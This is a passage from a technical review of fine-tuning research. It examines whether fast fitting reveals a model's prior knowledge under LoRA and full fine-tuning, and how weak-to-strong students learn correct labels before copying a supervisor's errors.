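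Adding known facts slowed the learning of unknown ones. In ten epochs, the model reached 92% with one known fact for each of the 3,000 unknown ones, but only 48% with ten known facts for each. The adapter probably didn't run out of room, since 3,000 answers at 15 bits each take up about 1% of it and the known facts should need little more. The model still trained on each unknown fact once per epoch, but the interval between exposures grew from about 190 updates with no known facts to about 2,060 with ten for each unknown one, so the model may have forgotten more in between. That could also happen under full fine-tuning, so the slowdown isn't necessarily an effect of LoRA.

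Tan and colleagues also tested how many exposures an adapter needs to store an answer when it has far more capacity than it needs. They planted 36 random eight-digit numbers among 2,000 training questions and trained a rank-4 adapter for three epochs. The numbers amounted to less than 1,000 bits, and the adapter had 2.2 million trainable parameters. It had stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in each number after 3 exposures, 18.9 after 12, and 23.8 after 48. By then, the model gave each correct digit a probability of roughly 80%. Long answers can therefore take dozens of exposures even when the adapter has capacity to spare.

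The same adapter stored none of these numbers under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers it produces itself. The model never produced any of the numbers, so it never received a reward.

Some evidence suggests that low-rank adapters learn less in practice. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, taught two models with 8 billion weights invented phone numbers and false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". They used ranks from 2 to 1,024 and up to 20,000 tokens of data. Accuracy fell as the amount of data grew, and it fell earlier at lower ranks.

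They conclude that an adapter has a finite capacity that depends on its rank. However, 20,000 tokens contain at most about 340,000 bits, even if each is drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000. At 2 bits per trainable number, a rank-2 adapter on just one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in each of Llama's 32 layers could store about a million bits. Low-rank adapters may have lost accuracy because their training was too short or their learning rate too low, rather than because they were full.

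### LoRA's best learning rate

The usual tenfold increase in learning rate from full fine-tuning to LoRA may be too small. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested many learning rates on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Each run was one epoch on 5,000 examples from one of four business datasets. LoRA did best at about $10^{-3}$ for every model size, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. At $3 \times 10^{-3}$ some runs became unstable, mostly with larger models.

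With a suitable learning rate for each method, LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss, though full fine-tuning was at least as good in all 72 comparisons. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a similarly close result for a classifier that identifies unsafe prompts. When each method had its own learning rate, LoRA reached 84.5% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 84.1%. Changing the rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points. These scores measure how well a model handles new examples, so they don't show how fast it memorizes isolated facts.

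Many studies of LoRA used a learning rate that may not have suited it. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a fixed rate. When they tuned the rate for ordinary LoRA and nine variants, the best scores were within 1 to 2% of one another, although the best rates for some methods differed by a factor of ten. They link the different rates to differences in the curvature of the loss at the start of training.

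The learning rate also complicates the best-known comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024). In programming and mathematics, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA and needed fewer examples, but LoRA preserved more of the model's other abilities. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, which may explain part of the difference.

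However, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) shows that full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate. In its experiments, full fine-tuning always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting at some stage of the run. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA usually forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well. So a low learning rate may explain why LoRA learns less in some experiments, but it's unlikely to be the only reason LoRA forgets less.

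Two experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggest that the learning rate can matter more than the size of the adapter. The rank-1 adapter learned all 500 of its new facts in ten epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used an adapter with about 95 times as many trainable numbers and the same scaling factor of 2, but started at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. About 30% of their codes without latent knowledge were still unlearned after 20 epochs, despite up to five exposures per epoch. The codes were probably harder to learn than names, and the scoring was stricter, but the hundredfold difference in learning rate likely caused much of the delay.

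Comparisons like this must also account for the scaling factor $\alpha/r$, because a larger value turns the same change in $B$ into a larger change in the model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* says that dividing by $r$ makes the best learning rate nearly independent of rank, while *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* says it shifts whenever the adapter changes size.

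### Adapters trained on wrong labels

A wrong label is like an unknown fact in that the model can't infer it from other examples, so a small adapter might be slow to memorize it. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that an adapter learns the patterns shared by correctly labelled examples in early epochs and memorizes wrong labels later, at a time that depends on the adapter's rank and the share of wrong labels. The paper proposes finding wrong labels by comparing the predictions of a high-rank and a low-rank adapter.

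*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the limited capacity of small adapters protected them from wrong labels but also made it harder for them to learn from correct ones. Small adapters may therefore be as slow to store new facts as they are to store errors.

*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares LoRA and full fine-tuning example by example. The models classified how pairs of sentences were related, and human annotators had disagreed on the labels for some pairs. Models learned these contested examples more slowly under both methods. Full fine-tuning eventually fitted them, but under LoRA the loss on them rose above its starting value in all four models of one type. LoRA therefore widened the gap between clear and contested examples. However, a contested label isn't necessarily wrong, and the model may have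 had prior knowledge of either kind of example.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same facts

No published study appears to have compared the difference in learning speed between known and unknown examples under LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same model and data. Gekhman and colleagues used only full fine-tuning, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used only LoRA.

Kaplan and colleagues come closest to measuring how LoRA affects the speed difference, but they don't report how many epochs it took to fit known and unknown facts. On the same mixture of both, LoRA learned more slowly than full fine-tuning but eventually fitted almost the same share of the unknown facts, about 95% at both rank 16 and rank 64, compared with 94.6% for full fine-tuning. LoRA also caused somewhat less forgetting. Accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 81.4% for rank 16 and 83.4% for rank 64, compared with 78.0% for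 full fine-tuning.

Both methods ran at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a twentieth of the rate O'Neill and colleagues found best for LoRA. The slower learning could therefore come from the low rate rather than a lack of capacity. In the short runs by Dai and colleagues, also at a low rate, LoRA took 2.5 to 5 times as many epochs as full fine-tuning to learn new facts. Each run taught only a few facts, so a lack of capacity can't have been the reason.

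Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning directly would be easier than comparing model sizes because both methods can start from the same pretrained model, so each fact would have the same label and starting probability under both. Researchers would need to run each method at several learning rates, including its best one, and compare how many unknown facts each had fitted once it had fitted 95% of the known ones. If LoRA had fitted fewer, fast fitting would be better evidence of prior knowledge under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

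### Training only the attention layers

Developers can also train a small part of a model without an adapter, by updating some of its original weights and freezing the rest. Kaplan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that the choice of layers had a very large effect on which facts the model fitted. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for a fitted fact at the end of training, which is the share of known facts fitted divided by the share of unknown facts fitted.

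| Weights trained | Known facts fitted | Unknown facts fitted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0% | 94.6% | 1.05 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 99.7% | 94.1% | 1.06 |
| Attention layers only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 95 |

When only the attention layers were trained, a fitted fact was almost certainly one the model already knew, whereas a model with all its weights trained had fitted known and unknown facts at almost the same rate by the end. A shortage of trainable weights can't explain the result, because the attention layers have roughly 150 million weights and 8,000 unknown answers at 15 bits each need only 120,000 bits. The model could evidently learn to give bare answers by changing how it moves information between positions, but at this learning rate it could hardly store new facts that way.

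This result may not hold for larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, training all the attention weights still led to the forgetting that comes with learning new facts. Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix to prevent it. All the known facts in the table were HighlyKnown, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention-only training would fit weakly known facts or miss them along with the unknown ones.

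## Errors copied from a weak supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. Wrongly labelled examples are a third kind, besides known and unknown ones, because fitting them can mean unlearning a correct answer. Suppose a weak model's label gave "Mary Baker Eddy" as the founder of Science of Mind. The model that Gekhman and colleagues tested already gives the correct answer, "Ernest Holmes", so training would have to make that name less likely as well as make the wrong one more likely.

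Some wrong labels don't contradict the strong model. If the strong model has no answer to a question, it learns a wrong label like any other unknown fact. It will fit a wrong label as quickly as a known example if it already makes the same mistake as its supervisor.

The argument from speed implies that the strong model will fit correct labels before wrong ones, so early stopping should keep it from learning most of the errors. But the delay may be short when there are only two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 95%, the wrong answer starts at 5%. In the simplified log-odds calculation with $\eta k = 0.5$, the model fits that wrong label after 8 exposures, compared with 16 for a new fact that starts at 0.1%.

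### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They used chess puzzles, 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, and a reward-modelling task, in which a model predicts which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred. For the language datasets, they trained the weak model on correct labels for half of the questions, then trained the strong model on the weak model's labels for the other half.

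Their score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. In one small image-classification test, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels (the ceiling) 74.9%. The PGR is therefore $7.6 / 18.3$, or about 42%.

Students almost always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students, but in reward modelling it was usually only about 10%. On chess, fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors made some strong students worse than they were before fine-tuning.

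When the gap in compute between student and supervisor was small, the student's accuracy on the true answers typically rose throughout training, but when the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

At that point the student had trained on each example at most once, so repetition can't explain the fall. The student was also getting worse on questions outside the training set, so it must have been learning something general about the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing particular wrong labels. Burns and colleagues did not report which training labels the student had fitted at each point, so the curves show only that it learned the task before it learned the errors. A large gap between supervisor and student can come from a worse supervisor as well as a larger student, and a worse supervisor makes more errors to copy.

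To see how much early stopping could help, they picked the point in each run where accuracy on the true answers was highest. This isn't usable in practice, because anyone with the true answers could train on them. A practical alternative is to stop when the student agrees most with the supervisor on held-out questions, but copying the supervisor's errors also raises that agreement. The table shows how much stopping based on the true labels raised PGR. The confidence loss in the fourth row changes the training objective.

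| Task and training | Compared with | Added PGR, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, plain training | End of training | 15 |
| Language tasks, plain training | Stopping by weak labels | 10 |
| Language tasks, plain training, large gaps only | Stopping by weak labels | 15 |
| Language tasks, confidence loss, large gaps only | Stopping by weak labels | About 5 |
| Reward modelling, plain training | End of training | About 5 |

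These figures are in points of PGR, not accuracy. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy. The figures may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements tends to be above the true value.

The confidence loss trains the student partly on its own answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

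Here CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the target answer. The student's prediction is $f$, the weak label is $f_w$, and $\hat{f}$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to as much as 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student can more easily keep answers that its supervisor contradicts. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. True-label stopping then helped less, which suggests that the student was copying fewer errors.

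### Larger students and their supervisors' mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of held-out questions on which student and supervisor gave the same answer. Under plain training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that was always right would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor on exactly 70% of questions, so higher agreement means that the two share some mistakes. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's wrong answers less often than smaller ones did, even though larger models memorize text in fewer exposures.

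Agreement with the supervisor's errors can't separate copying from ordinary error. When the supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, a student that also gets it wrong must give the same answer, whatever the reason for its mistake. The rate of agreement is therefore the student's own error rate on those questions, which is probably lower for larger models under any kind of training. A better measure would subtract the errors that the same student makes after training on correct labels.

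The result is still encouraging for weak-to-strong training, because the larger students kept more of their correct answers. It doesn't show that they memorize wrong labels more slowly, because the questions were held out and the runs on the language tasks lasted at most two epochs.

Longer training can remove the student's lead over its supervisor. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to pick the preferred reply in a harmlessness dataset, with the smallest model in each family as the supervisor. With more epochs, the students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, fell below its supervisor's 90.95%. It would have matched its supervisor if it had copied it perfectly, so it must have added mistakes of its own, perhaps by memorizing some of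 its roughly 4,000 training examples.

Yao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a student can get ahead:

$$d(F^*, F_{sw}) \geq d(F^*, F_w) - C\sqrt{d(F_w, F_{sw})}$$

The distance $d$ measures how much two sets of predictions differ. The symbols $F^*$, $F_w$ and $F_{sw}$ stand for the true labels, the supervisor and the student, and $C$ is a constant. The last term depends on how much the student and supervisor disagree. Training on weak labels shrinks this disagreement, and if it reached zero, the student could be no better than its supervisor.

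### A proof that correct labels can come first

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that in a simplified setting, early stopping can work as the argument from speed predicts. Each input has three patches, like parts of an image. Two contain signals about the label and the third is random noise. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The weak model is a linear network that can use only the easy signals, so it does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. The strong model is a two-layer network that could in principle classify every input correctly.

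They prove that, with high probability, there is a point in training at which the student gives the true label for every training example, including those the supervisor labelled wrongly. At that point, it also makes almost no errors on new inputs. It can do this because many inputs contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label these inputs correctly, and the student learns the hard signal from them.

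The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Easy signals are stronger or more common than hard ones, and inputs with both kinds greatly outnumber inputs with only hard signals. Each hard signal therefore appears with many more correct labels than wrong ones.
- The training set is large enough for signals that recur across inputs to outweigh the noise in each input.
- The inputs have very many dimensions, and the learning rate and the student's starting weights are small.

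The theorem guarantees that a good stopping point exists but doesn't show how to find it without the true labels. Its upper bound on the number of updates before that point is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a stopping time that works at one rate may be far too late at another. It also guarantees nothing about a student that trains for longer. The theorem doesn't apply when there is too little data. Oh and colleagues prove that in this case the student eventually fits every label, right or wrong. Its accuracy on new inputs then depends on how much data it had.

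In an experiment with 20,000 examples and a supervisor that was right 85.1% of the time, the student became almost perfect on new inputs, then lost that advantage with further training. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that correct labels produce only small updates once the student has fitted them, while the wrong labels still produce large ones and eventually dominate. Inputs with both signals were only as common as inputs with hard signals alone, so the effect can occur even when the theorem's condition on the mixture isn't met.

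The student in this theorem starts from random weights, so it has no prior knowledge. It fits the correct labels first because they share signals. A student fitting correct labels before wrong ones is therefore not enough to show that the labels elicited something it already knew. Pretraining does play a role in one of the simplified models in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), where the student learns easy features from its teacher and gets the hard ones from its own pretraining.

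*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses an infinitely wide student that learns each part of the task at its own speed and learns the teacher's random errors later. Different tasks need different stopping times, and the best times for different parts of one task can conflict. If the teacher cannot represent some part of the task, no stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor. The student in Oh and colleagues' theorem, however, learns what its teacher can't, probably because the mixed inputs link the hard signals to easy ones.

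### Removing wrong labels before training

Since nobody can find the best stopping point without the true labels, another approach is to remove wrong labels before training. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the examples the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had more success with mathematics problems. They sampled ten solutions to each problem from the weak model and kept the problem only if enough of the solutions reached the same answer. Stricter filtering gave more accurate labels but removed the harder problems, and the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Past some point, stricter filtering made the strong model worse. They therefore trained the strong model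 on the filtered set and had it answer the discarded problems. They added its consistent answers to the filtered set and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on everything.

These are the results on GSM8K, the set of school math problems:

| Strong model | Measure | All weak labels | After filtering | After adding back problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Accuracy | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
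| Llama 3 70B | PGR | 7% | 99% | 121% |
| DeepSeek 67B | Accuracy | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek 67B | PGR | 51% | 83% | 90% |

A PGR above 100% means the student beat the same model trained on the reference solutions, so that model wasn't a true ceiling. The Llama scores also show how misleading PGR can be when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. The reported figures imply a gap of only 5.6 points of accuracy for Llama, compared with 27.3 for DeepSeek. Llama's accuracy rose less than DeepSeek's (6.3 points against 10.6), but its PGR rose almost three times as much. With 1,319 test questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which equals about 20 points of PGR for Llama.

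The accuracy gains are large enough to show that better training data helped. But Shi and colleagues trained every student for two epochs and did not track when it fitted right and wrong answers, so their results don't show whether students learn wrong answers later than right ones. Also, if the weak model makes the same mistake in all ten solutions, their filter treats that wrong answer as confident.

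### Errors that are easy to learn

Consistent mistakes are also the fastest for a student to learn. A wrong label is slow to fit if the student has to store it separately, like the location of Benedict. But if the supervisor's errors follow a simple rule, every example that fits the rule helps to teach it. Suppose a supervisor mislabels the longest 5% of 10,000 questions. In one epoch, the student sees each question once but sees 500 examples of the rule. It may well learn the rule as fast as it learns the task, in which case stopping early can't produce a student that has learned the task but not the rule.

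Burns and colleagues trained student models on several sets of labels that had the same share of errors but different patterns of errors. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the student began copying the errors much sooner than it did with a real weak model's labels. When they flipped labels at random, the student often kept improving throughout training, because it could learn the task from the correct labels and the errors had no pattern to learn.

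They also trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the representation's features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student did little better than its supervisor when it learned from the supervisor's labels, but much better when it learned from labels with random errors at the same rate. When they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, the student roughly matched that supervisor's original accuracy, because it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

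Preliminary tests with LoRA at several ranks, intended to limit copying, showed no improvement. A small adapter may have trouble storing thousands of separate wrong answers, but a simple rule that produces them would need little capacity.

In the most extreme test, every question ended with the supervisor's label, so the student could match the weak labels just by repeating them. The average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the confidence loss, it dropped from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a clear gain.

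Human supervisors may be closer to this extreme than weak models are. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a future model could be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their students had no comparable training in predicting weak models, which may make weak-to-strong training look more effective than it would be with human supervisors.

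## When fitting speed stops being evidence of prior knowledge

Fast fitting is evidence of prior knowledge only if the same training fits unknown examples more slowly. If the model has fitted an example by a given time, the likelihood ratio is the share of known examples fitted by then divided by the share of unknown ones. If it has not, the ratio is the share of known examples not yet fitted divided by the share of unknown ones not yet fitted. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of prior knowledge unchanged.

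### What 20 epochs of training reveal

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi plot the share of medical terms whose codes their model had learned by each epoch. By epoch 20 it had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of those without. Terms with latent knowledge were thus only about 1.4 times as likely to have been learned, so having learned a term by then is weak evidence of prior knowledge. Not having learned it is stronger evidence that prior knowledge was absent, because terms without latent knowledge were about 19 times as likely to remain unlearned (30.3% against 1.6%).

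With a 50% prior that the model had latent knowledge of a term, the probability rises to 59% if the model learned the term and falls to 5% if it didn't. In this experiment, the model had latent knowledge of only about 8% of the terms. With that prior, the probability rises to about 11% for a learned term and falls to less than 0.5% for an unlearned one.

The asymmetry arises because the model cannot learn more than 100% of the known terms. If it learns 69.7% of the unknown terms, the ratio for a learned term can be at most $1/0.697$, or 1.43. A ratio of 10 is possible only if the model learns at most a tenth of the unknown terms. The ratio for an unlearned term has no such ceiling, because it grows as the model leaves fewer known terms unlearned.

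But the 19 to 1 ratio is imprecise. The group with latent knowledge had only about 60 terms, so the 1.6% left unlearned is a single term. If the model had missed one more, the ratio would have been about 9 to 1, while the 1.4 to 1 ratio would hardly have changed. A 95% confidence interval for the share of known terms left unlearned runs from practically zero to almost 9%, so the true ratio could be as low as 3.5 to 1 or in the hundreds.

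The paper's discussion section instead gives shares of 100% and 60%, which would make the ratio for a learned term about 1.7. The plotted shares fit the other results better. They average to the reported overall figure of 71.9% if about 8% of the terms had latent knowledge, which is close to what the mean learning times imply. The shares in the discussion would average to 71.9% only if about 30% of the terms had latent knowledge.

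### Checking earlier in training

The paper's text gives these shares only for epoch 20, but it also gives the mean learning times and the epochs in which learning was fastest. Smooth curves that match those numbers give estimates of the shares at earlier epochs, but these estimates could be off by about 10 percentage points.

| Epoch | Learned, with latent knowledge | Learned, without | Odds for knowledge if learned | Odds against knowledge if not learned |
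|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 65% | About 13% | 5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 5 | About 90% | About 28% | 3 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 10 | 98% | About 52% | 1.9 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% | 1.4 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

The odds columns assume that a term was equally likely to be known or unknown before the check. Checking earlier in training makes a learned term stronger evidence of prior knowledge and an unlearned term weaker evidence against it. Unlearned terms are most informative around epoch 10, by which time the model had stopped learning terms it had latent knowledge of. It kept learning the others after that, so the share of unlearned terms fell in the unknown group but stayed the same in the known group.

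Checking early in training does not make up for a low starting probability. With 8% of terms already known, a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the probability that a term learned by epoch 3 was known beforehand to only about 30%, so most of the terms learned by then were ones for which the model had shown no latent knowledge. If half the training set had been known, the same ratio would give 83%.

A full log gives more evidence than a single check. If the model learns a term in epoch 15, a check at epoch 20 counts the term as learned, which slightly favours prior knowledge. But the model learned practically no terms with latent knowledge after epoch 10, so the exact epoch is strong evidence against prior knowledge. It is therefore better to compare how fast the model was learning terms with and without latent knowledge in the epoch when it learned the example than to check only whether it had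 learned the example by the end.

### When the model has fitted everything

Once the model has fitted every known and unknown example, as PaLM 2-S had by epoch 50 in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the ratio for a fitted example is exactly 1, and no unfitted examples remain to count as evidence against prior knowledge. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi cite earlier work suggesting that, under some conditions, a model can learn nearly all such codes with up to 100 epochs of training, so a longer run might well have brought their ratio of 1.4 closer to 1.

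This mainly affects people, such as outside evaluators, who have the finished model but not its training log.

### When both kinds are fitted between two checks

Checking too rarely during training can also hide the difference in fitting speed. Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model fitted nearly all its known facts within one to two epochs, so checking once per epoch would give only one or two readings in that time.

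Suppose training includes five paraphrases of each fact per epoch, and the learning rate is high. After one exposure, the model has fitted 80% of the known facts and 20% of the unknown ones, a ratio of 4. After all five, at the end of the epoch, it has fitted 99% and 95%, a ratio of 1.04. A researcher who checks only at the end of the epoch might conclude that prior knowledge made no difference.

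More frequent checks solve this problem, but partway through an epoch the model has trained on some examples more often than on others. A fair comparison therefore uses known and unknown examples that the model has trained on the same number of times.

### When something other than knowledge sets the speed

Frequent checks don't help if the model fits some examples quickly for reasons unrelated to what it knew. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment, the hazard ratio for learning a term was 2.72 for latent knowledge and 2.42 for each standard deviation increase in the term's number of disease annotations. The model should therefore learn an unknown term with about 1.13 standard deviations more annotations than average as fast as a term with latent knowledge and an average number of annotations, since $2.42^{1.13} \approx 2.72$.

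If the annotation measure is roughly normally distributed, about 13% of terms are at least that far above average. That includes more than 90 of the terms without latent knowledge, while the whole group with latent knowledge has only about 60 terms. Selecting the terms learned quickly would therefore mostly select well-documented ones. Terms whose codes appeared more often in medical articles were also learned faster, by a factor of 1.44 per standard deviation, but the frequency of the term itself had no detectable effect.

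Guessable answers cause a different problem. Suppose a model has no information about which of 50 countries a village is in and gives each the same probability. The right country has about a 97% chance of appearing at least once in 170 sampled answers, so SliCK would probably label the example as known. One exposure could then be enough to put that country ahead of the other 49, and the model would fit the example at once despite having known nothing about the village. Keeping the same mix of question types among known and unknown examples, as Gekhman and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because even within one question type some place names make the country easier to guess than others.

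Longer answers take longer to fit because the model has to get every token right. Suppose it has a 10% chance per epoch of learning each token of an unknown answer, independently of the others. A one-token answer then takes 10 epochs on average, and a three-token answer takes about 18. If the unknown examples in a dataset have longer answers, part of the gap in fitting speed will come from their length.

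An unfamiliar format can even make a model fit a known fact more slowly than a new one. A model may know a person's year of birth but have to learn an unusual notation before it can write the year as the training answer requires. It could fit a new fact with an ordinary one-word answer sooner. A student model can also quickly learn the mistakes in a weak supervisor's labels if those mistakes follow a simple rule, even if it had no tendency to make them before.

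Researchers can measure some of these influences and adjust for them, as the Cox model does for annotations, but they can't adjust for influences they haven't identified. Adjusting for annotation counts could also remove some of the prior knowledge that speed was supposed to detect, if those counts reflect knowledge too weak for sampling to reveal.

### The circularity objection

Researchers label examples as known or unknown by sampling the model's answers. If the right answer appears in the samples, they already know the model can produce it, so fitting speed adds no evidence of that. Speed can add information only about examples whose right answers never appeared. But those examples are all labeled unknown, whether the model has hidden knowledge of the answer or lacks it entirely. The measured speed difference between known and unknown examples therefore can't show how fast the model fits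 hidden knowledge compared with facts it lacks.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Inside-Out* that sampling misses some knowledge. They asked each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on four subjects chosen because the answers are hard to guess: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1 as candidates, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

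They then measured how well each model could rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Some rankings used only the probabilities the model gives to its outputs. Another used a linear classifier, a simple statistical model they trained to recognize correct answers from the language model's internal activity. The classifier ranked answers better than any of the output-based methods in all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms.

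For 56% of the questions, every answer the model generated was wrong. For 9%, the model never produced the correct answer, but the classifier still ranked it above every wrong one. If both percentages are of all the questions, the classifier could use the model's internal activity to identify the correct answer to about one in six of the questions that sampling would mark as unknown.

This depends on trusting the classifier, which has some support, since using it to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% relative to greedy answers. The amount of hidden knowledge varied between models. The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, the family that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used.

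Gekhman and colleagues' earlier estimate was much lower, at most about 3%, based on the share of Unknown test questions their fine-tuned models answered correctly. But that test detects only knowledge that shows in the answers after training on other facts, while the classifier is meant to detect knowledge that the model might never express. The studies also used different models and questions, so the true share of hidden knowledge in any unknown group could be near either figure or outside the range between them.

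The difference would have a large effect on the early evidence. Suppose the model had hidden knowledge of one in six of the terms without detected latent knowledge, and learned these as fast as the terms whose codes appeared in its samples. By epoch 3 it would have learned about 65% of them, which would account for most of the 13% learned in the whole group. It would have learned only about 3% of the truly new terms, so the likelihood ratio would be about 20 instead of 5.

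The model might just as well learn hidden facts no faster than new ones. In the approximation $\eta k(1-p)$, prior knowledge can speed up fitting by raising the answer's starting probability $p$ or by raising $k$, which measures how strongly the trainable weights affect the answer. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples has a very low starting probability, regardless of what a classifier can detect in the model's internal activity, so only a larger $k$ could make it fast to fit. *Inside-Out* used its training questions to train the classifier, not to fine-tune the language models, so its results don't show whether hidden facts have a larger $k$.

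Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model was slower to learn terms whose codes had appeared in fewer of its samples. This is weak evidence that fainter knowledge gives a smaller speed advantage. If the trend continues below the level that sampling can detect, the difference in fitting speed nearly disappears among the examples for which researchers most need it. On the other hand, the model probably had a little latent knowledge of some terms whose codes never appeared in 50 samples.

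Despite the objection, speed could still replace some sampling and so take less compute. A researcher could sample answers for a few hundred examples, measure how fast the model fits the known and unknown ones, and use speed alone to classify the rest. The saving may be small, however, because a check after each of 20 epochs takes at least 20 answers per example, compared with 50 samples in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's test and 170 answers in SliCK. This method also can't find knowledge that sampling would have missed.

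### Calibrating speed on facts that are certainly new

The best reply to the circularity objection is to measure how fast the model learns facts it cannot have known. Researchers could mix these facts into the training set as controls, with the same learning rate, format and number of exposures as the other items. The controls would give the denominator of the likelihood ratio without relying on sampling.

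For example, suppose the model has fitted 2% of the controls by epoch 3, but 10% of the real examples whose answers never appeared in its samples. If the controls are a fair match for real new facts, the model would have fitted only about 2% of those real examples if it had known none of them. The other 8 percentage points would be evidence of hidden knowledge. If the model had fitted 2% of both, there would be no evidence of hidden knowledge from fitting speed, either because there was none or because it didn't help the model learn.

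The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If the model has fitted none of 100 controls by epoch 3, the true rate of early fitting among controls could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level, so a researcher could not justify a likelihood ratio above about 33. With 1,000 controls and no early fits, that limit rises to about 330.

Controls should match the real examples in answer type, answer length and question wording. They also have to be repeated as often and spread evenly over the learning-rate schedule. This matching solves most of the problems of guessable answers, length and format. The main difficulty with invented facts is that it can't match how much the model already associates with the subject of the question.

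### The case against invented facts

Gekhman and colleagues' reasons for keeping invented facts out of their study of hallucination apply equally to controls for fitting speed.

A fact about an invented person is certain to be new, but it lacks the associations that a model has with the subjects of most real new facts. These associations could make a real new fact faster to learn, because the model can connect it to related information, or slower, because the model already assigns high probability to a different answer. Controls about invented people would be learned more slowly than real new facts in the first case and faster in the second.

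Models could also be too slow to fit controls that pair a real subject with a false answer, such as London as Barack Obama's birthplace, because training may have to overwrite the true answer. In the simplified calculation with $\eta k = 0.5$, a false answer with a starting probability of one in 10,000 takes 21 exposures to fit, while an unknown answer that starts at one in 1,000 takes 16. Researchers who compare ordinary new facts with false answers could therefore mistake the faster fitting of the new facts for hidden knowledge.

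More controls of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this kind of error. Suppose a model has fitted 84% of a set of examples by epoch 20. Given the fitted shares Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi reported, 98.4% for known terms and 69.7% for unknown ones, half of the set was probably known. If the controls were harder than real new facts and the model had fitted only 59.7% of them, the same calculation would wrongly put the known share at 63%.

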